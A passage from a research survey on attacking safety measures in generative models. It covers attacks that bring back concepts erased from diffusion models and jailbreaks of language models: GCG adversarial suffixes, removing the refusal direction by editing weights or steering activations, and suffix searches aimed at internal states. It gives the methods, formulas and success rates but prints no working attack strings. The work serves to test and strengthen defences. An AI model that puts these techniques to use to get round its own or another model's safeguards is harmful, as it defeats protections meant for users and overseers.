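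A third route is to keep the prompt unchanged and search for the right starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) ran erased models backwards from a finished picture, using the model's noise predictions at every step, to find noise that would lead to it. They tried nine erasure methods and six concepts and could reproduce the pictures closely in each case. A single picture also had many suitable starting noises, some far apart.

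They then tested whether the model might plausibly draw the recovered noise by chance. Their measure compares this noise with noise recovered from unrelated photos. A value of 1 means both sets are equally far from ordinary random noise, and higher values mean better erasure. The highest value for any erased concept was 2.49, for parachutes under ESD, which still left a lot of overlap.

This measure is limited because Stable Diffusion draws its starting noise from a normal distribution, where a vector's likelihood depends only on its length. A vector of ordinary length can still contain a pattern that random draws would almost never produce. So the experiment shows that suitable noise exists, but not how often a user would get it.

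### Ordinary random seeds

In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues measured this directly. They generated one picture for each of 200 nudity prompts from a public benchmark, using the benchmark's fixed seed (the number that determines the starting noise), and then twenty more per prompt with other seeds. They optimised neither the prompts nor the noise. A classifier scored each picture for nudity from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a failure.

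The last column below gives the share of new pictures that contained nudity, using only pictures from prompts that passed with the fixed seed.

| Erasure method | Failures, fixed seed | Failures, twenty seeds | Nudity after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| Unified concept editing | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
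| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

A fixed seed gives roughly the right overall failure rate, because lucky and unlucky draws average out over 200 prompts, but it is much less reliable for any single prompt. With ESD, 172 prompts passed, but 7% of their new pictures, or roughly 240, contained nudity. If these belong to the same 4,000 pictures as the 510 total failures, the other 270 or so came from the 28 prompts that had failed, which means those prompts failed only about half the time with new seeds.

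A prompt that fails on 7% of seeds passes a one-seed test 93% of the time and a twenty-seed test 23% of the time. A tester would need 42 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it fail. The 7% for ESD is an average, and the failures may be concentrated in a few prompts, so this calculation doesn't apply to every prompt that passed.

The result also changes how to read the UnlearnDiffAtk figures. Zhang and colleagues used one seed per prompt, so some of the 113 nudity prompts that ESD "blocked" would presumably have produced nudity on another seed without any attack. The search therefore adds less for a user who can retry with new seeds than the fixed-seed comparison suggests.

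Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way erasure methods choose their training examples. A concept appears only from certain starting noises, but these methods sample noises evenly and can make only a few updates before damaging the rest of the model. Most updates therefore use noises that were already safe. They propose drawing twenty noises at a time, generating a picture from each, scoring the pictures with a classifier, and training on the four that show the concept most strongly.

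This fix cut ESD's failures over twenty seeds from 510 to 201, ACE's from 491 to 60, EAP's from 1,142 to 638 and Receler's from 693 to 326. Training used one nudity classifier and testing used another, so the improvement didn't come merely from exploiting the training classifier's errors, and human ratings broadly agreed. The effect on picture quality was mixed. The usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. It improved slightly for ESD (18.49 to 18.32) and more for Receler (18.66 to 17.27), but got worse for ACE (18.45 to 18.97) and EAP (16.70 to 17.75). The paper acknowledges that the fix lowers the failure rate but doesn't rule out rare bad seeds.

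### A broken link or a missing picture

These results make more sense with the distinction that Lu and colleagues draw between guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to write it. For a picture $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The first factor is how readily the model produces the picture with no prompt, and the second is how strongly it connects the picture with the words. Erasure can make $p(x\mid c)$ small by reducing either factor. If it only breaks the connection with the words, it should still be possible to elicit the picture another way. If it makes the picture itself improbable, other methods should fail too.

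Lu and colleagues also tried to bring erased concepts back without searching for an input. In one test, the original model drew the first ten of fifty steps and the erased model finished the picture. The concept appeared in 54.8% of pictures finished by models with only their cross-attention layers retrained, but in 3.2% of those finished by gradient-ascent models. In another test, they added extra noise at every step to push the model further from its usual path. The concept returned in 30.7% of cases for the cross-attention models and 2.7% for the gradient-ascent models. For the cross-attention models, that was more than UnlearnDiffAtk's 21.0%, although the noise test kept the best of several runs.

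STEREO, which includes adversarial prompts in its erasure training, fits neither description. Its models drew the concept 6.3% of the time under textual inversion and 1.1% with the extra noise, but 21.2% when the original model had done the first ten steps. A tester who only searched for prompts would have rated STEREO much closer to true removal.

### Recovery or injection

A half-drawn church gives a model an obvious hint, and an optimised input may do the same. Textual inversion began as a way to teach a model something new, and *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes it as a technique that lets users inject concepts from a few reference pictures. Its success on an erased model might therefore show that the model can learn the concept quickly, rather than that it had retained it.

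How serious this objection is depends on how much information the input can hold.

| Route | What it takes from the erased model | What the tester controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, new seeds | Finished pictures | The number of tries |
| Ring-A-Bell | Nothing | The words of a prompt |
| ReLAPSe | Denoising errors | The words of a prompt |
| Concept inversion | Gradients of the denoising error | 768 numbers for each learned word |
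| Recovered noise | Noise predictions, run backwards | 16,384 numbers |

Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most 78 bits, far too few to store a picture. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has exactly as many numbers as the compressed picture it turns into, so deliberately chosen noise could in principle contain the whole picture. A random seed contains no information about the erased concept, and picking the best of twenty seeds adds only a little over four bits, so if nudity returns with an ordinary prompt and a random seed, it must have come from the model.

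Typed prompts fall in between, because they can't contain a picture but can describe one. A prompt that asks for thick, swirling brushstrokes may get something like a Van Gogh from a model that has lost the concept of the painter but can still render brushstrokes. Producing a forbidden picture this way is still a safety failure, but it doesn't show that the erased concept survived.

The cleanest control is to run the same search on a model that never learned the concept. Pham and colleagues tested this by comparing concepts that were common in Stable Diffusion's training data with others that were probably absent, and by training two small models from scratch on handwritten digits. Textual inversion worked much worse when the training data didn't represent the concept well. This suggests that the search recovers a concept still in the model, but it doesn't rule out that the search also injects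 some of it. Digits are also far simpler than nudity or a painting style.

Textual inversion's failure on gradient-ascent models counts less against injection because those models were damaged in general and may have lost some of their ability to learn from a new word vector. A tester could check this by using textual inversion to teach every erased model an object that none of them had seen. If the cross-attention models learned it as easily as they brought back Van Gogh, their high recovery rate would be only weak evidence that they still held the erased concepts. If the gradient-ascent models couldn't learn the new object either, their low score would be weak evidence that erasure had removed anything.

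Evidence from recovered noise needs controls the most, and the results of existing controls are worrying. *TINA+* (2026) reports that even a random diffusion model can seem to contain a path to the concept under standard inversion, and concludes that the standard method can't show whether an erased model kept the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. After they put the squares back in order, the picture's measured similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's. The model can hardly have stored a shuffled church, so some of what inversion recovers must come from a general ability to reproduce pictures.

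In their defence, they point out that the shuffled picture was reconstructed less accurately than the intact church and needed less likely noise. Its negative log-likelihood was 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the church. Random noise of this size averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, so the shuffled picture is about seven standard deviations above the average and the church about two below. The measure does separate these two pictures, but one example isn't enough to set a threshold.

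### Training against the attacks

AdvUnlearn, from the group behind UnlearnDiffAtk, alternates between searching for a prompt addition that brings the concept back from the current model and applying ESD's erasure rule to the resulting prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the simplest version cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. Penalising changes on 243 harmless prompts lowered FID to 19.88, but raised the attack's success rate back to 64.79%.

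Retraining the text encoder instead of the denoising network gave a much better trade-off between robustness and image quality. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 21.13% of the time, and the model's FID was 19.34. The full training takes about 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster version takes under four hours, but the attack succeeds against it 28.87% of the time.

*AEGIS* returns to the denoising network. Its starting point is that ESD erases one word, such as "nudity", and leaves related words close to their old meaning. AEGIS searches for an embedding nearer the centre of the whole group and trains the model away from that. To protect everything else, it penalises changes to the weights and adjusts this penalty where it conflicts with the erasure. The AdvUnlearn that it outperforms is the weaker version with the retrained denoising network, which explains why the paper judges AdvUnlearn so harshly.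 Both papers report the same figures for ESD, so their results against UnlearnDiffAtk can go side by side:

| Concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24%, FID 18.18 | 21.13%, FID 19.34 | 8.45%, FID 17.43 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36%, FID 18.71 | 2%, FID 16.96 | 12%, FID 17.25 |
| Church | 60%, FID 20.95 | 6%, FID 18.06 | 6%, FID 19.06 |

The unedited model has an FID of 16.70, so neither defence reduces general quality much by this measure. AEGIS is clearly better on nudity, while AdvUnlearn is better on Van Gogh and slightly better on churches, where the attack rates are equal. AEGIS did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity 26.76% of the time.

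AdvUnlearn's low rates rose under other attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, concept inversion raised the rate to 39.44% for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 36% for churches. ReLAPSe-S later reached 93.66%, 74% and 92% on the same concepts. The text encoder seems to have learned to resist prompts like those in its training, and a language model can bypass that resistance by rewriting the whole prompt. AdvUnlearn doesn't change the denoising network, which generates the images. AEGIS does, but its main tests use only three attacks, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, all of which were already public when its developers designed the defence.

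## Gradient search and the refusal direction in language models

The attacks on image models search for a prompt that lowers the denoising error on a forbidden picture. A language model has no denoising error, so a search for prompts that get past its refusals needs a different score. In 2023, researchers scored each prompt by how likely the model was to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. They later tried using the model's internal refusal signal instead, which raised the question of whether typed text can do everything that changing the activations directly can.

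### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, after it. The search tries to make the model open its reply with a sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. For a request $x$, a suffix $s$ and a target opening with tokens $y_1,\ldots,y_H$, GCG minimises

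$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(y_i\mid x,s,y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})$$

The target is only the opening of an answer, because a request has many possible answers and a tester would otherwise have to write one in full. Once a model has agreed, it usually goes on to answer. The opening also restates the request, because a suffix could get a single word of agreement by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

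To choose tokens, GCG represents each position in the suffix as a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every number. If $g_a$ is the gradient for the current token and $g_b$ is the gradient for a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by an estimated $g_b-g_a$. For a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, one pass gives about 640,000 such estimates.

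The estimates are rough because a gradient describes very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. For example, the gradient might predict that one swap will lower the loss by 0.8 and another by 0.5, but when the program runs the model with each swap, the first raises the loss by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.4. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest true loss, and starts again from the new suffix.

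This search can get stuck because it changes one token at a time, and finding a better suffix may require changing several at once. Its success also depends heavily on small design choices. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, tests replacements at only one position per step, whereas GCG considers all positions. With the same number of model runs per step, AutoPrompt made the open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 3% and 57%.

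A search can fail even when a working suffix exists. Zou and colleagues also searched for a separate suffix for each harmful request to Llama 2, and succeeded on 56% of requests. When they searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, it succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones. A suffix made for one request should work on it at least as well as a shared suffix does, so many of the individual failures probably came from the search getting stuck.

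Training against attacks makes the search harder still. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) studied defences on a deliberately simple task, stopping a model from writing the word "purple". Against adversarially trained models, GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a handwritten starting point, but it could still find working suffixes. A tester who kept to the original budget could have missed them and concluded that the model was safer than it was.

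GCG needs white-box access to find a suffix, but anyone can then add that suffix to a prompt. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes found on open models against commercial ones. At least one of several suffixes drew a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 for 86.6% of requests, but only 2.1% for Claude 2. Such suffixes transfer poorly to recent models.

### The refusal direction

GCG targets the model's output without identifying what inside the model produces a refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of refusals in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

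They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens that follow the user's message, just before the reply begins. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x)$$

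Here $h(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$. This gives one candidate vector for every layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions. The refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model much.

To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along $r$. With $\hat r$ for the vector rescaled to length 1, the operation is

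$$h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with an average of $(4,5)$ for harmful instructions and $(1,1)$ for harmless ones. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. An activation of $(5,5)$ has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times5=7$ along this direction. Subtracting $7\times(0.6,0.8)$ leaves $(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no component along it. The harmless average has a component of 1.4, so removing the component entirely doesn't turn a harmful request's activation into a typical harmless one.

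The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals, and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that it might be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also built the removal into the weights by editing every matrix that writes to the activations so that it can't write along $\hat r$. This has exactly the same effect and needs no harmful example answers or further training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in the largest model of each of the five families. The knowledge behind the harmful answers must already have been in the models, as with the ten-example fine-tuning of GPT-3.5.

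They compared the weight edit with GCG on 159 harmful tasks from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and judged the responses with HarmBench's own classifier. GCG searched for a new suffix for each task. The system prompt in the table is the developer's standing instruction to the model.

| Model | Weight edit, with system prompt | Weight edit, without it | GCG, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
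| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

With the system prompt in place, GCG beat the weight edit on all three Llama 2 models, by a factor of eight on the largest. A tester who treated the edit's results as an upper limit on prompt attacks would have badly underestimated them. The edit does far better without the system prompt, which anyone who can edit the weights can also remove. An internal attack can therefore be a poor guide to prompt attacks if the tester leaves other defences on, much as Safe Latent Diffusion's steering weakened P4D's search.

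At the end of the same paper, Arditi and colleagues took one suffix found by gradient search that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful instructions. The refusal signal dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads (the parts of the model that draw information from earlier tokens) that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This suffix worked by suppressing the refusal direction, but a test of one suffix on one small model can't show that others do.

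### More than one direction

The method is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses it to compute the direction for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But later work has shown that a single direction does not fully account for refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left harmless answers unchanged. They then looked for several perpendicular vectors $b_1,\ldots,b_N$ such that every mixture

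$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\cdots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0$$

with at least one positive weight also controls refusal. They found such sets, which they call concept cones, so these models have infinitely many refusal directions.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one at an early layer can change how strongly later layers express another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found more than one. This suggests that refusal has several separate mechanisms. However, gradient descent looks for vectors that disrupt refusal, and the model may not normally use those vectors to refuse. It is similarly unclear whether concept inversion in image models finds something already in the model or creates it.

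In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by averaging activations, as Arditi and colleagues had, but separately for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing to help with crime or hate speech, asking for missing information and declining tasks the model can't do. The cosine similarity between two of the resulting directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

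The directions' effects differed more clearly when they were removed. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals in most of the safety categories collapsed, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. For testing safety refusals, one direction may therefore be a fair approximation, even though it doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

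Two other results bear on what the direction represents. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found five features that affect refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. Amplifying one of them raised refusals on a set of unsafe prompts from 58% to 96% but lowered accuracy on MMLU from 69% to 36%. The model never refused a question on the general benchmarks, so that feature must do more than control refusal.

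*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. The harmfulness direction appeared while the model read the instruction, and the refusal direction appeared at the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful, so a search that only lowers the refusal signal may leave in place something else that affects the answer.

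Developers can also make the direction harder to find. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews several such defences, including one that adds a decoy signal to harmful prompts. An attacker who averages activations then finds the decoy, and removing it leaves the refusals intact. A tester who uses this attack gets a false pass, because the attack estimated the wrong direction and another method might still find the real ones.

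### Aiming the search at an internal state

If a suffix works by suppressing the refusal signal, a search can target that signal directly. Such a search keeps GCG's token swaps but replaces the target sentence with a target for the activations. It doesn't need the model's output, so each run can stop at the last layer whose activations it uses.

In March 2025, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, released a method of this kind called Subspace Rerouting. Its general loss is

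$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_k\alpha_k\,d_k(e_k,E_k)$$

where $e_k$ is the activation at the $k$-th chosen layer, $E_k$ is the region where the program wants it to be, $d_k$ measures how far away it is, and $\alpha_k$ sets the weight of that layer. The probe version trains a linear classifier at each chosen layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then searches for a suffix that makes the classifiers label a harmful request harmless. The steering version searches for a suffix that moves the activations along the refusal direction by a chosen amount. A third version targets attention heads and worked much less well.

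Winninger and colleagues tested four small open models. They judged success with a filter for refusal phrases, a language model and manual checks of unclear cases.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Steering version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 54% | 84% |

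The fastest attacks on Llama 3.2 1B took 14 seconds. The gap between the steering and classifier versions is odd, because the classifiers point in almost the same direction as the refusal vector. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for the steering version. If so, most of the difference between 40% and 80% on Llama 3.2 3B comes from that choice.

Crossing the internal boundary didn't always produce a harmful answer. Many suffixes from the probe version led models to discuss bombs but then write Python code with a class named "Bomb". Winninger and colleagues blame a training set with too many hacking examples, which presumably led the classifiers to treat anything unlike hacking as harmless.

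They also varied how many layers the probe version targeted on Llama 3.2 1B, using only three added tokens. When they targeted one middle layer, the attack failed every time. The suffix moved that layer's activations to the harmless side, but later layers moved them back. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when they targeted two layers and 100% when they targeted three. To suppress refusal, the suffix apparently has to keep activations on the harmless side through most of the network.

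Cakar, Guan and Kehe made a broader comparison in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (July 2026). Their method, Activation-Guided GCG, minimises the squared component of the activations along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They tested versions that minimise it in different places, giving each 200 steps to find one suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat that would work on many requests. They then scored the replies to new requests using a check for standard refusal phrases, Meta's LlamaGuard safety classifier, and HarmBench's classifier.

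| Where the search suppressed refusal | No refusal phrase | LlamaGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer, one position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| One layer, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed directly | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Suppressing the signal at all layers and positions scored 91% on the phrase check, compared with 84% for suppressing it at one site. Cakar and colleagues suggest that the model spreads refusal across its layers and positions, or that the broader objective gives the search more useful gradients. The other results don't fit either explanation neatly, because targeting all layers alone or all positions alone did worse than targeting one site.

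The phrase check is also a poor measure of harm. With no suffix, it counted 39% of replies as successes, although neither classifier found any of them harmful. On HarmBench, the broad objective scored 1% and the single site 4%, which reverses the ranking, but with rates this low neither suffix had much effect.

By contrast, removing the direction directly gave 62% on HarmBench. The low rates here mostly reflect a search that ran for 200 steps on a single shared suffix, so they don't show that Llama 2 has an internal weakness that prompts can't exploit. Arditi and colleagues had already reported 34.5% for GCG on the same model, with the same kind of judge, when the search made a new suffix for each task.

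The same paper reports that, at the compute used, attacks succeeded less often on larger models. These attacks used a different method, Soft-GCG, which aims at a target sentence. It keeps a blend of many tokens at each position and gradually forces each blend towards a single token, whereas GCG swaps tokens. It ran 33 times faster than GCG. After 500 steps on Google's Gemma 3 models, it got past the phrase check 57.7% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 33.6% at 4 billion and never at 12 billion. (The 270-million-parameter model scored 100%, but its output had become incoherent.) Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal may be spread more widely in larger models, but a larger model may only need a longer search. They also didn't try the activation objective on any Gemma model.

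Direct changes to activations show no such steady decline with size. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) steered eight newer open models by adding a vector for a chosen concept to the activations as each model ran. They found the vector in two ways and had xAI's Grok-4 judge the replies to 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
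| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The larger model was more vulnerable in the Llama and Qwen pairs and less vulnerable in the GPT-oss pair. The two methods gave opposite rankings for the Phi models. A tester using only Representation Engineering would have passed Phi-4 14B, which the other method broke on more than half of the requests. The zeros for GPT-oss-120B mean that the search found no steering strength at which the model mostly complied. It kept refusing under weak steering and produced gibberish under strong steering. Both methods produced this result, so it is the best evidence of internal robustness in the table, but the Phi results show how easily another vector could change it.

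### Reproducing steering with text

None of these experiments directly tests whether a suffix can have the same effect as a particular internal change. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, an ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis posted in November 2026, Akar set out to test this with a method called ActGCG.

The program first adds a steering vector to the model's activations at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, and records the result at four layers. It then turns the steering off and searches for a suffix that produces the same activations by itself:

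$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x,s)-t_{\ell,p}\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $t_{\ell,p}$ is the steered activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $a_{\ell,p}(x,s)$ is the activation that request $x$ produces with suffix $s$. The formatting tokens are the same for every request, so they are a convenient place to compare the two activations.

Akar tried this for two behaviours. One vector, the average difference between German and English texts, makes the model answer in German. The other is Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction with its sign reversed. Each search took 250 steps. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the thesis measures the steering itself as well as the suffix, so the two can go side by side with ordinary GCG:

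| Behaviour and judge | Requests | Steering | ActGCG suffix | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, language detector | 30 | 90.0% | 86.7% | 36.7% |
| Anti-refusal, phrase check | 22 | 81.8% | 90.9% | 36.4% |
| Anti-refusal, HarmBench | 22 | 50.0% | 27.3% | 13.6% |

For German, the suffix succeeded almost as often as steering, 26 times compared with 27. On three other small models, the suffix succeeded at least 96% of the time. Akar also made a steering vector from the suffixes by averaging the changes they caused in the activations. This vector produced German for 80% of requests.

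The anti-refusal suffix removed refusal phrases slightly more often than steering did but produced harmful answers about half as often. Akar found no strong difference between the two behaviours in how closely the suffixes matched the target activations, even though they reproduced the effects of steering less well for refusal. Akar suggests that the vector may have more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving harmful answers, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can stop refusing while still representing a request as harmful.

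Several results suggest that the shortfall is smaller than it looks. With 22 requests, chance could plausibly produce the gap on HarmBench, where steering succeeded on 11 and the search on 6. Doubling the search to 500 steps raised Gemma's rate to 31.8% and Qwen3 1.7B's from 40.9% to 54.5%. A single suffix that Akar trained on 22 requests, one from each of the same 22 categories, succeeded on 10 of them (45.5%), one fewer than steering. As with Zou and colleagues' shared suffix, the individual searches had evidently missed better suffixes.

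A soft suffix, which replaces the tokens with freely adjustable vectors as textual inversion does for a word, could help show whether a search failed because it was weak or because the target activations can't be reached. On German with weaker steering, Gemma reached 96.7% with a soft suffix but only 53.3% with real tokens, so the activations were reachable and the shortfall came from the search over text. Akar ran this test only on German. If a soft suffix also closed the gap for refusal, the restriction to real tokens would be the obstacle there too.

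German is also unusually easy to elicit through the input, since a user can simply ask for it. When Akar had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rewrite a shared suffix as readable text halfway through the search, success on new requests rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, and the resulting suffix worked every time on the larger Gemma 2 9B. The same step generally made anti-refusal suffixes worse. Safety training may explain the difference, because it teaches a model to resist plain-language requests that would otherwise produce harmful answers, but not requests for German.

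The thesis also casts doubt on Subspace Rerouting's success rates. Akar re-judged Winninger and colleagues' outputs with the HarmBench classifier and got substantially lower rates than they had reported. Because the outputs were the same, the difference must come from the judge. In new runs on Gemma 2 2B, a steering version that used the original choice of position succeeded on one of 22 requests (4.5%) by HarmBench and on all 22 by the phrase check. Winninger and colleagues had reported 54% on other requests. Reading the activations at the same positions as ActGCG raised the HarmBench figure to 22.7%, close to ActGCG's 27.3%. The new runs don't cover the stronger probe version, but its reported rates of 80% to 91% probably also depend on a lenient judge.

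Whether text can reproduce an internal change therefore seems to depend on the behaviour. If a tester makes a model comply by steering it, the model can still do what it was trained to refuse, and its refusals have a weak point. The tester needs a separate search over inputs to find out whether a user could exploit that weak point, and two behaviours on small models are too few to predict the result for a third.

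### States that no prompt can reach

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. A model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so the probability that adding a steering vector to one of them gives exactly another is zero.

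Steering vectors aren't random, because a tester computes them from the model itself, and the full proof has to account for this. It shows that when weights start out random and then go through ordinary training, adding a vector made by subtracting averages still produces, with probability one, activations that no prompt can produce. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations at the next token will differ.

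The theorem doesn't cover near matches, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. It also applies to steering towards German as much as to steering refusal. Akar's suffixes never reproduced the steered activations exactly, but the model still answered in German, so a behaviour can be reachable even when the exact steered state is not.

Mishra and colleagues' experiments support this distinction. They gave Llama 3.2 1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with harmful answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered activations. The examples must have produced harmful answers by a different internal route, so a defence that blocked the steered state would not necessarily have prevented those answers.

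The same paper provides the clearest case of an internal weakness without a matching prompt weakness. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple attack that fixes how the model's reply begins, on 572 harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the simple attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. They also tested a version that had undergone latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand bounded changes to its activations. The simple attack never succeeded against this version, but steering still worked 91.0% of the time. These figures rely on only a phrase check. They show that a model can resist one prompt attack and still be vulnerable to steering, but a proper search might have found a prompt that worked.

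Other evidence suggests that models' weaknesses to adversarial prompts and to internal changes overlap. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, argue that adversarial prompts share a mechanism, which is to suppress the refusal direction. They trained three models to refuse even when that direction was removed from their activations. The models became much more robust to a wide range of attacks, with much less computation than training on the attacks themselves would need. Training against the internal change would not have protected the models so well against prompts if the two had nothing in common. But the mechanism can't be universal if many examples in a prompt can stop refusals by another route.

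## Using the model's own judgement of its failures

Computing gradients or a refusal direction requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a model why it refused. Language models can often identify the instruction that made them refuse, and can usually tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. In 2026, researchers used both abilities to look for weaknesses, and OpenAI trained one model specifically to attack others.

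### Diagnosing a failed attack

Automated red-teaming usually runs in a loop. A program tries an attack, and if it fails, a language model works out what went wrong and writes a better one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, treated these as two separate jobs. If $x_k$ is the attack on attempt $k$ and $\tau_k$ is the record of what the target did, a critic $C$ writes a diagnosis and a proposer $P$ turns it into the next attack:

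$$c_k=C(\tau_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=P(x_k,c_k)$$

Either job can go to the target session, the conversation that has just resisted the attack, or to a separate session. The target session still has its instructions, everything its tools returned and, in some systems, its own reasoning. A separate session gets only the record that the program passes on. Kang and colleagues used the same model for both jobs within each comparison, so neither session ran on a more capable model.

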